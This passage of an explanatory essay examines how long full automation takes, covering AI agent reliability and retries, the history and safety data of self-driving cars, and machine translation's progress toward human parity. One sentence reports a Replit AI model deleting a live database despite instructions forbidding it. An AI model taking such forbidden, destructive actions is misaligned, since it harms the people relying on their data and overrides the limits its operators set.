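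The researchers' practical advice holds regardless of the scoring. An agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable working alone.

### When trying again is enough

Software can do some of that reviewing. A ten-step workflow that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds only 35% of the time. Suppose it detects and undoes every failed step, and makes up to three independent attempts at each one. Each step then succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the whole workflow succeeds 99% of the time. This takes an average of 1.11 attempts per step, or about 11% more work.

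The guest post in VentureBeat recommends building agents with software that checks every output against fixed formats and business rules, retries a limited number of times, and takes only reversible actions unless someone approves an irreversible one. When the retries run out, the software passes the job to a person. The post counts this handover as a completed workflow, though it would not qualify under the strictest standard of full automation.

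Retrying removes only the failures that the check catches. If 10% of attempts fail and the check misses one failure in 100, about 0.1% of the results that pass will still be wrong, however many attempts the software makes. A program that verifies mathematical proofs misses almost no failures, but few jobs have a check that reliable.

Repeated attempts also tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose an agent with GPT-5's pattern always completes a third of tasks, never completes another third, and has a 50% chance on each of the rest. It would complete half of all tasks on the first attempt, and only 67% after ten attempts, even with a perfect check to identify any success. A second system could help with the remaining third if it failed on different tasks.

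Some failures can't be fixed by trying again. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A company can reverse that kind of mistake if it keeps backups, but it can't undo a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

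## Self-driving cars: early demonstrations and slow completion

A company needs a very low failure rate before it can remove the driver from a car. Cars were steering themselves on public motorways by 1995, but the general public could not order a driverless ride until 2020. Full automation here means nobody in the car has to be ready to take over, although remote staff may help. No company has met the much harder standard of driving everywhere that people drive.

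### From the motorway to the first service

In 1987, Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues at the Bundeswehr University Munich got a van to drive itself at up to 96 km/h on an empty stretch of motorway. In 1995, their Mercedes drove itself for about 95% of a trip from Munich to Denmark and back in ordinary traffic. The same year, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles while they worked the pedals.

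The cars in these projects drove themselves for nearly the whole distance. But the projects had chosen a simple kind of driving, with no oncoming traffic, traffic lights or pedestrians, and a person sat ready to correct each mistake.

In 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered just over seven miles of the roughly 140-mile course. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In 2007, six finished a course of about 60 miles through a mock town, where they had to obey traffic rules and deal with other moving cars. The organisers had closed the town to the public, so the vehicles did not encounter children, cyclists or drunk drivers.

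Google hired engineers from the winning teams and started its own project in January 2009. Its founders set a target of driving ten difficult 100-mile routes in California, each without human intervention, and the team met it in 2010. The project, which Google renamed Waymo in 2016, began sending cars without drivers onto public roads near Phoenix in 2017. It opened a driverless service there to the public in October 2020.

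The team therefore completed the ten routes in less than two of the nearly twelve years between the project's start and its first public driverless service, or about 15% of the time. The routes took an even smaller share of the effort, because the early team was tiny. Dmitri Dolgov, an early team member who now helps run Waymo, has estimated that a demonstration is very little of the work.

### The forecasts of 2012 to 2019

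Many of the people who made the boldest forecasts ran the projects. The table adds some of their forecasts to the press predictions Mitchell collected.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2012: Sergey Brin of Google expects ordinary people to have access within five years | Waymo's public driverless service opened in 2020, in part of one metropolitan area |
| 2016: Lyft's president expects self-driving cars to provide most Lyft rides within five years | People still drove almost all of them in 2021 |
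| 2016: Ford plans a ride-hailing car without a steering wheel for 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| 2016: Elon Musk expects a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
| 2017: General Motors plans robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began public driverless rides in 2022 |
| 2018: Waymo plans enough cars for up to a million trips a day by about 2022 | Waymo provided about 57,000 a day in February 2026 |

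Brin's forecast was the least wrong because it required only a service that some people could use. The other forecasts also required mass production, operation in many cities or an unrestricted route. A forecaster who correctly dated the first driverless service would still have been far too early about those further requirements.

### What took the time

Much of the time after the early demonstrations went to handling rare situations, because each further nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes a lot of work when a job has a long tail of unusual cases. A Cruise car encountered one such case in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The Cruise software then misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is the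 right response to most minor crashes, but here it made her injuries worse. To write an exception for this case, a programmer would have had to imagine a person under the car.

California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because regulators believed the company had withheld information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

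Ordinary traffic is also hard, because a car has to predict what other people will do. If each of five road users at a junction has three plausible next moves, there are 243 (3⁵) combinations. The car's own movement changes which combinations are likely, because a driver may give way to a car that edges forward but not to one that waits. The planner has to ignore some combinations, since a car that guarded against all 243 would never turn left across traffic, but it will sometimes cause a crash if it considers only the most likely.

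Before it opens in a city, Waymo sends out cars with people at the wheel to map lanes, kerbs, signs and signals in detail, so that the software has less to work out on the road. But the company has to repeat this in every city and keep the maps up to date, and the cars still have to cope when roadworks have made a map wrong.

Companies postponed driving in the worst weather by starting in places with milder conditions. Waymo explains in the notes to its safety data that the cities in the data have no significant snowfall, so neither its own figures nor those for human drivers include driving in snow. In September 2026, Waymo opened to riders in Denver, which has snowy winters.

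Motorways show how much the required reliability matters. Engineers demonstrated self-driving on motorways first, but Waymo offered public rides on them only in late 2025, five years after it opened in Phoenix. A robotaxi that can't handle a situation on a city street can usually stop and wait for help, but stopping on a motorway is dangerous, and collisions there happen at higher speeds. Waymo halted motorway trips in the spring of 2026 and resumed them more than two months later, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

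The cars were also too expensive at first. A single high-end lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, cost about $75,000 in the project's early years. Waymo reported in 2017 that making its own lidar had cut this cost by over 90%. Baidu, the largest robotaxi operator in China, put the price of its whole RT6 vehicle at about $28,000 in 2024.

Permits caused further delays, especially in California, where one agency licenses driverless cars and another, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether companies may charge passengers. Waymo had been carrying staff around San Francisco without drivers for over a year before the commission let it charge for driverless rides at all hours in August 2023. Three years later the commission approved Waymo's expansion to parts of 18 counties.

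### The miles needed to prove safety

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far test cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' death rate were close to the human rate, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

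Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove self-driving cars safe by test driving alone before selling them. A company can accumulate the necessary miles by carrying passengers, but then it has to deploy the cars before it has finished proving they are safe.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. At about four million miles a week, it reached Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million within days. But that figure applies only if there are no deaths, whoever is at fault, and Waymo's cars had already been in at least two fatal crashes, both in 2025. In each crash, another vehicle ran into the Waymo. With two deaths, the same calculation requires about 578 million miles. The national death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving because it includes fast rural roads, where crashes are more often fatal.

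Until self-driving cars have driven enough miles to compare deaths, researchers can compare injuries, which are much more common. Before driverless services grew, journalists and investors relied on disengagements, a weaker measure.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars with a person at the wheel to report every disengagement, meaning each time the person takes over, or the software hands over, for safety reasons. Miles per disengagement can be a misleading measure of how well a company's cars drive. In the reports for 2022, Cruise had one disengagement per 95,901 miles and Waymo had one per about 17,000, so Cruise looked more than five times as good. Within a year, Cruise had lost its permits and Waymo was expanding.

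Companies can influence this number a lot. They decide which takeovers were necessary for safety, often by simulating what the car would have done next. Cruise's figure was based on nine disengagements. Companies also choose the roads, and testing on easy ones produces a better figure than seeking out difficult junctions to learn from. The reports also leave out driverless operation, the most advanced kind, because there is no driver to take over.

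### How Waymo's crashes compare with people's

The main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports the study's finding that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Waymo has since applied the method to its longer driving record.

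The researchers start with police crash reports and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out motorways. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary widely by location. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on San Francisco streets like those Waymo uses, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. The researchers also raise the human injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

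| Crashes per million miles, to June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo had about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, which is enough to show a large difference but not its exact size. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot match its driving to human driving by time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.

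Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. It had 88 of these, only 48% fewer than expected, compared with 96% fewer for injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. The figures include crashes regardless of fault, and better software can do little to prevent another driver from hitting a stopped car from behind. The rate of rear-end collisions may not fall much further while people drive most of the other cars.

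Waymo's own staff produced those results. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, provides an outside check. IIHS researchers removed duplicates and trivial incidents from federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own estimate.

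Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The total also depends on a judgement about which crashes people would report. The institute could calculate rates only for Waymo, because no other company published its driverless mileage.

Insurance claims avoid some of these problems. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. Human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. These reductions, of 88% and 92%, are larger than those in the crash data, which may be because liability claims roughly reflect fault.

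All three comparisons suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver on the streets where they operate. The comparisons don't cover snow or unmapped roads, and their results don't apply to other companies' cars.

### Growth up to late 2026

In February 2023, Waymo reported its first million miles without a driver (Waymo, 2023). It has since reached a pace of more than a million miles every two days. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months. eWeek noted that at this rate Waymo would probably reach a million rides a week by early 2026. Hong (2026) reports that it was giving a little over 400,000 a week in February 2026. Growth since April 2025 had slowed to a rate at which rides double about every 15 months.

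Growth in rides can slow for lack of customers, even if driving has not become harder to automate. In California, Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier. But according to Hubbard, who analysed the regulator's data, rides in the third quarter fell 3% from the second while miles driven rose 18%. Nearly 48% of the miles had no passenger. Those figures suggest that for part of the summer Waymo had more cars on the road than its customers needed, though it may have been using some of the empty cars to prepare for new areas.

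Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg estimates that total more than 3,600 cars, with over 1,200 in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles but only dozens in some newer cities.

Waymo has met the technical standard but hasn't yet shown that it can meet the economic one. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The division also contains other businesses, so these figures don't show how much Waymo loses per ride.

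Chinese companies reached a similar scale at about the same time. Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service provided 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and more than 250,000 a week that October. Its competitors Pony.ai and WeRide each had about 1,000 robotaxis by early 2026.

Tesla is several years behind on driverless mileage. It started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee supervising in each car. According to *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026), the Austin fleet appeared to be running without these supervisors in August 2026. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's total unsupervised mileage rose from 380,000 in late July to over a million by 3 September.

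Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had driven 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company did not say whether this included supervised driving. Even if none of it was supervised, human drivers average about 0.1 deaths over that distance, so having no deaths would be very weak evidence about the risk of fatal crashes.

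### How much remote help the cars need

When Waymo's software cannot resolve a situation, it can send a remote worker a question, such as whether a lane is closed. The worker answers or suggests a path, but the software keeps control of the car. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

In the California data, Hubbard counts 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026. That is one for every 25 rides or 200 miles, and about 73 an hour across the state. If each took five minutes, about six people working without a break could handle them all. In 2023, *The New York Times* reported that Cruise employed 1.5 support workers per car and that its staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The two companies may define assistance differently, but the gap is too wide for that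 to explain much of it.

The amount of help needed per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters of 2026, so total demand for help is growing with the fleet. Meeting that demand still takes much less labour than having one driver per car.

A bigger problem is that many cars can need help at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many cars requested confirmation from staff at the same time that the replies came late, and cars blocked the streets. Waymo suspended the service. A company that hires enough staff for an average hour will have too few during the rare events that its software handles worst.

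### Whether better methods shortened the end

The long delay before 2020 has two rival explanations. The last part of automating driving may be inherently hard, so any method would have needed many years of work on rare cases. Or the methods of 2015 may have been inadequate, and learned driving models may have sped up the last part once they became available.

In 2015, neural networks recognised cars and pedestrians in sensor data, but programmers wrote much of the code that decided how to respond, and each new rule could conflict with older ones. A learned driving model instead trains on recorded driving to predict how everyone will move and to choose a path. Tesla replaced over 300,000 lines of hand-written code with such a model in early 2024. At Waymo, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 500,000 hours of driving and found that prediction errors fell as a power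 law of training computation. Waymo could reduce these errors by training larger models on more data, without writing a rule for each case.

If each city has its own hard last part, Waymo's tenth city launch should take about as long as its second. Later launches should go much faster if most of the difficulty lay in a component that every city shares. The table compares how long Waymo took in different cities to go from its first driverless operation, usually with employees as passengers, to letting anyone order a ride.

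| City | First driverless operation | Open to anyone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | November 2017 | October 2020 | 35 months |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | June 2024 | 27 months |
| Los Angeles | early 2023 | November 2024 | about 21 months |
| San Diego | about July 2026 | October 2026 | about 3 months |

Waymo opened in four metropolitan areas between 2020 and 2024. By the end of October 2026 it was in 15 US cities, with 15 more planned. Waymo announced in July that driverless operation would soon start in Tampa and San Diego, and it opened both to everyone on 14 October (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

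This is strong evidence that most of the work carries over from one city to the next. It fits the ten-task example, in which a team that seems stuck is building a component that makes the remaining tasks easy. Automating driving in an additional city has become much easier since 2020.

Waymo's faster expansion is weaker evidence that learned models were the component responsible. Waymo got its first driverless service running in 2020, before the large models of recent years. It then gained cars, a safety record to show regulators, and money, including $16 billion from investors in February 2026 alone. Any of these would speed up launches. It also chose many warm cities in states with few restrictions, such as Texas and Florida. Tesla adopted a learned model more than two years before it could remove the supervisors from its Austin fleet, so the model did not eliminate the slow work on reliability.

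The most plausible account combines the two explanations. It took a decade of work on rare cases to first reach an acceptable failure rate, and learned models probably helped Waymo reuse that work elsewhere. A better test would compare cities with similar weather and laws before and after a software change, but no company has published such a comparison.

### Driving anywhere

The engineering body SAE International classifies cars as Level 4 if they need no human supervision under certain conditions, and Level 5 if they can drive without human input under all conditions. Waymo's cars are Level 4. The insurers' institute noted in July 2026 that Level 5 cars did not yet exist.

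The difference is huge when measured by area. Bloomberg's estimates put Waymo's service zones at about 3,900 square kilometres in September 2026, or about 0.04% of US land area. This share understates Waymo's progress, because people do much of their driving in cities. In late October, Waymo added nearly 650 square kilometres (250 square miles) in about a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

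A Level 4 operator can also limit which rare situations its cars face. It can leave out mountain roads, suspend the service in a storm and send a worker to collect a stranded car. But a privately owned car that drives itself from a farm to a ski resort has to handle whatever is on the way. Adding cities one at a time will eventually cover most trips, but the remaining roads will have the fewest passengers to pay for maps and support staff, much like the last houses on a telephone network.

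Tesla hopes to avoid this by using cameras and a general driving model instead of detailed maps of each city, but so far it has opened its robotaxi service one area at a time. Its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was operating only in Austin and Dallas at the start of December 2026. Tesla has said that customers may receive Cybercabs by the end of the year, but they would not be able to use them (Dow, 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*).

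Musk is "99% confident" that Tesla's unsupervised driving will work everywhere on Earth in 2027, according to *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* (Ehsan, 2026). Minutes later, he was more cautious when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab, and his earlier forecasts are a reason to doubt the date. If Tesla did succeed, the case that inadequate methods slowed completion would become much stronger, because one general model would have covered in a few years the places that city-by-city mapping had not.

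## Machine translation: what remained after near-human scores

Machine translation follows a third pattern. Its quality has risen fairly steadily for decades, and raters now often score it above human translation. People still disagree about whether translation is fully automated, because the remaining work is different in kind from the work machines already do. Full automation here means that a machine-translated text reaches its readers without anyone checking it and serves them as well as a professional's translation would.

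### The box in the pen

In 1960 Bar-Hillel, who coined the term "first-step fallacy", argued that no machine could produce high-quality translations without human help. He based the argument on a short story in which a boy named John finds the toy box he was looking for. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and many languages have a different word for each. Readers of English choose the enclosure without noticing the choice, because they know that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing tool. A translator needs that fact about sizes, but grammars and dictionaries do not contain it.

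Bar-Hillel considered giving the machine an encyclopedia but rejected the idea as "utterly chimerical" because nobody could list everything people know. The practical options were to accept worse translations or have a person finish the machine's work.

In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, reached a similar conclusion on grounds of cost. It found machine translation slower and less accurate than human translation, and about twice as expensive. When translators tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than translating from scratch, six found it about the same and eight found it easier. The committee also saw no shortage of human translators. The government had spent about $20 million on the field, and funding fell sharply after the report. ALPAC was right about the systems of its day, but because funding fell, the slow American progress in the following years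 is weak evidence of how hard translation was.

### From rules to neural networks

Early systems relied on dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists wrote by hand, and they could work well when the subject was narrow. From 1977, a Canadian system called Météo translated public weather forecasts from English into French. The forecasts used a small vocabulary, and an ambiguous word like "pen" never came up. Météo's designers had limited the kind of text it had to translate, much as a robotaxi company limits the streets its cars drive on.

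Around 1990, researchers at IBM replaced the rules with statistics. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which appear in both English and French, to estimate which words and phrases correspond. Researchers could then improve translations by adding more data instead of writing more rules. But these systems chose each phrase based on only a few neighbouring words, so they could translate "pen" correctly only if a word that clarified its meaning was nearby.

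Neural systems use the whole sentence when they choose each word. Google switched to one in 2016 and asked people to rate translations of single sentences from 0 to 6. From English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.89, the new one 5.43 and human translators 5.50, so the new system closed almost 90% of the gap between the old system and humans. From Chinese to English, the scores were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64, so it closed about 60%.

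### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018, Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that they had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They asked bilingual crowd workers to score translated sentences one at a time, from 0 to 100, against the Chinese original. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the system's scores and those of human translations. Their best system and a new professional translation scored within a point of each other, at around 69.

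Careless raters make parity easier to reach under this definition, because the more random their scores are, the larger a real difference has to be before it is statistically significant.

Two groups re-examined the claim within months, using Microsoft's published output. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators whether they preferred the machine's translation or a person's. Some compared single sentences and others whole articles.

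| What the translators judged | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The machine's lead in single-sentence accuracy was small enough to be due to chance, but the translators significantly preferred the human versions of whole articles.

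Antonio Toral and colleagues also found that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences came from English articles translated into Chinese for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so those sentences were easier for the system to translate. When Toral's group used only sentences first written in Chinese and showed them in order, raters preferred the human translation. Professional translators also agreed with one another more than other raters did (a kappa of about 0.25 versus 0.13, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

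### Why single sentences hid the gap

Some mistakes are invisible in a single sentence. In one article, Microsoft's system gave the same phone service three different English names, including "WeChat Move" and "Twitter Move Car". Each name might seem acceptable on its own, but someone reading the article would think it described three services. Pronouns cause a similar problem because Chinese often leaves out the subject of a sentence, and the translator has to find it in an earlier one.

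Suppose one sentence in 20 contains a mistake of this kind. A rater who sees the sentences separately could give them all full marks. If the mistakes occur independently, a reader of a 20-sentence article has a 64% chance of meeting at least one. The arithmetic is the same as for the 20-step clerical job, but here testing each sentence separately misses the errors altogether.

Missing context was only part of the problem. Professional translators preferred the human translation for fluency even when they judged single sentences, so Microsoft's crowd workers had probably missed faults that were visible without context.

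### Machines against human references

Later tests dealt with most of these objections. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, now tests systems on whole documents written by native speakers. For most languages, professional annotators mark the errors in each passage and then score it from 0 to 100. They also score a professional human translation, called the reference, without assuming it is correct.

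In 2025, the human reference translation was in the top group for six of the 15 language pairs that had one, and the best system beat it in the other nine (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). A year earlier, the reference had been in the top group for seven of 11 pairs (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

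| Language pair, 2025 | Human reference | Best system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | −1.5 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | +4.2 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | +6.3 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | +7.9 |
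| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | +12.9 |

A system that beats the reference has outperformed one agency's work on one job. Different sponsors paid for the reference translations in different languages, and an automatic check also rated the Russian reference lowest, so some of the 13-point lead probably reflects a weak human translation. The organisers note that their references do not get the editing that a published novel or a court document would.

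Human translations also contain many errors. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined nine earlier WMT comparisons in which annotators had classified every error. Depending on the languages, between 19% and 87% of passages in the human reference translations had at least one error. The reference ranked first in five of the six comparisons from 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three from 2024.

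For ordinary text in widely used languages, then, machines have reached human parity under a much better test than Microsoft's. The 2026 round provides less evidence on this question because the organisers have largely stopped paying for translations from scratch. Any references are now machine output that people have corrected or software has selected, according to the description of the quality-prediction task in WMT (2026). For ten language pairs, no human was involved in producing the references. The 2026 results can therefore rank the systems, but they can't show whether the systems beat a translator working alone.

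### Scores that cannot replace a reader

Developers would make faster progress if a program could tell good translations from bad ones. Existing programs work fairly well on poor translations but are easy to fool. In 2025, the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for every language pair but one. Its developers had used automatic scores to train it, which may be why human annotators ranked it lower. It came first in the automatic ranking for Egyptian Arabic, but human annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100. Systems often produced Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task called for the Egyptian dialect.

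Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, ran into a similar problem when they built references for WMT 2026. Seven models translated 3,277 documents, and the researchers used automatic quality scores to choose which version of each to keep. About 145 of the chosen texts were in the wrong language. Of the texts meant to be in Kazakh, 51 of 198 were in Russian, and of those meant to be in Belarusian, 63 of 198 were in Ukrainian or Russian. The scoring programs had rated fluent text in the wrong language above correct translations. Adding a language check to the selection eliminated these errors, so the problem was easy to fix once the researchers knew about it.

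### Mistakes that nobody was looking for

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to collect the problems that remain. More than 300 contributors submitted 3,456 short texts, recordings and images in 109 languages, and at least eight of the ten systems the contributor tried had to mistranslate each one. Each contributor also supplied a correct translation and wrote rules describing the mistakes to look for. A translation passes only if it satisfies every rule.

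One example is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Czech has different words for male and female nurses, and the leading systems chose the female word, although only men can hold the men's record. Bar-Hillel described this problem 66 years earlier. Training on huge amounts of text has given models much of the knowledge that nobody could write down in an encyclopedia, but their translations do not always reflect it. Words with several meanings are still among the most common difficulties in the collection, along with metaphors and cultural references.

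The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 37% to 44% of the 911 texts used for scoring, depending on which model checked the rules. Google Translate passed under 4%. These figures do not measure how often systems fail on ordinary text, because the contributors kept only examples that most systems got wrong.

Showing the models the rules before they translated raised their average pass rate from 7% to 90%. Some of this rise is trivial, because a rule may give away the answer, for example by stating that the Polish-looking word "babka" means a pastry. But when the models had to write their own warnings first, the rate reached only 13%. The models can usually avoid a trap that someone points out, but they are poor at noticing traps themselves. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a programme of the 2026 conference, lists a report on specialist terms with a similar conclusion in its title, "The Hard Part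 is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them".

People miss these traps too. The researchers asked 22 bilingual annotators to score translations of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them. Once the annotators could see the rules, the average score for the human translations rose from 81 to 91 and Gemini's fell from 77 to 68, widening the gap from 4 points to 23. The same person had written the rules and the human translation, which favours the human side.

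### Rare languages, specialist terms and long texts

The world has about 7,000 languages, and most have little text for a model to learn from. For English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the best system in 2025 scored 9.8 out of 100, and commonly used models produced Swahili instead. The system technically beat the human reference, which scored 9.6, but such a low score for a professional translation suggests a problem with the reference or the scoring. The annotators also agreed with one another less than those for any other language. In the collection by Zouhar and colleagues, one system translated the phrase for "what's your name?" in Sandawe, another Tanzanian language, into an Arabic question about whether someone had seen the rabbit.

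Rare words are hard to translate for similar reasons. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language (2026)* tested three commercial models on texts by Galen, a physician who wrote in ancient Greek. It advises experts to treat translated technical terms as provisional and check them against the Greek, and recommends using word frequency to find the passages most likely to contain critical errors.

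Legal terms are also hard to translate because they name the institutions of a particular country. German speakers live under German, Austrian, Swiss and, in South Tyrol, Italian law, so a term that is correct in Germany may be wrong in South Tyrol. A translator has to know where the document will be used, and that information may not be in the text.

Literary texts received some of the highest scores at WMT in 2025. The best English-to-Russian system averaged 94.8 on fiction and 77.0 on speech, where errors in the automatic transcripts made translation harder. Kocmi and colleagues warn against concluding that literature is easy to translate. The English fiction came from a single amateur story, and the organisers selected the news and speech for difficulty but not the fiction. Annotators who look for errors may also give high marks to a correct translation that loses the author's voice.

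Length was still a problem for many models in that test. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the documents in one go with their paragraphs intact, but Claude 4 managed only 68% and a small Llama model 27%. The organisers had to give the models the rest one paragraph at a time, which removed the context that Läubli's translators found important. The longest documents were chapters of about 5,000 words, so the test could not show whether a system keeps a character's way of speaking consistent through a novel.

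### Correcting the machine's output

In most professional work, a person now makes up for these weaknesses by post-editing, or correcting a machine's translation instead of writing one from scratch. Bar-Hillel recommended this partnership. It saves time only if finding and fixing the errors takes less time than translating, and translators in ALPAC's trial were about as likely to find it harder as easier.

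Translated, a translation company in Rome, has published the longest record of how much correction machine translations need. Its measure, time to edit, is the average number of seconds per word that its translators spend checking and correcting a machine's suggestion. In 2022 the company reported that time to edit had fallen from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to about 2, based on more than two billion edits. It estimated that checking a colleague's translation takes about one second per word, and forecast that machines would reach this level, which it called the singularity in translation, before the end of the decade.

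The date depends on how one extends the curve. The time would reach one second in about 2027 if it kept falling by the same number of seconds each year, or in about 2031 if it fell by the same percentage. Translated also sells machine translation, and it chooses the translators, customers and software behind the figures. Easier texts or faster translators would lower the average time even if the machine's output stayed the same.

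Even at one second of editing per word, translation would not be fully automated, because a person would still spend 50 minutes on a 3,000-word document. Editing time also has a minimum, since an editor has to read every sentence to find the errors even when there are only a tenth as many to fix. The annotators scored Gemini's translations at 77 before they saw the rules, which suggests that an editor who reads quickly will miss some serious errors.

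### Translators' jobs and pay

Independent evidence suggests that machine translation has reduced demand for translators without eliminating it. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes of Oxford University compared 695 local labour markets in the United States between 2010 and 2023. Where Google Translate use rose by one percentage point more, translator employment grew by about 0.7 percentage points less. They estimate that the country would otherwise have added about 28,000 more translation jobs. Places that adopted the software faster may have differed in other ways, and nearly all of the period came before language models were widely used.

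Translators report a sharper change since then. In a January 2024 survey of members of the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers and translators, 36% of the translators said they had already lost work to generative AI and 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. People who had lost work may have been more likely to reply. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, by contrast, projected 2% growth in jobs for interpreters and translators between 2024 and 2034. But that figure combines translators with interpreters, who work with speech, and the bureau's wage data leave out the self-employed, who do much of the translating.

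These findings are compatible if machines now do much of the routine writing and people check it. Clients usually pay less per word for post-editing than for translation, so a translator can handle as many words as before and still earn less.

### When somebody has to answer for the text

Whether machine translation still needs human work depends mostly on what the reader will do with it. A traveller reading hotel reviews, or a lawyer searching 10,000 foreign-language emails for the 50 that matter, has been able to use unchecked output for years because they can tolerate some errors. Nobody would have paid a translator for most of this text, so full automation in this market mainly added translations that would not otherwise have existed.

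A patient signing a consent form can't check the translation and may suffer if it is wrong. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring healthcare providers to have a qualified human translator review machine translations when accuracy is essential or the text is critical to a patient's rights. Courts and registries in many countries accept a foreign birth certificate only with a translation signed by a sworn translator.

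The signature identifies someone who is liable for mistakes, which a higher score cannot do. If the law allowed it, a company could take on that liability by insuring its unchecked translations, as robotaxi companies insure their cars. The insurer would need to know how often serious errors occur, which average scores do not show.

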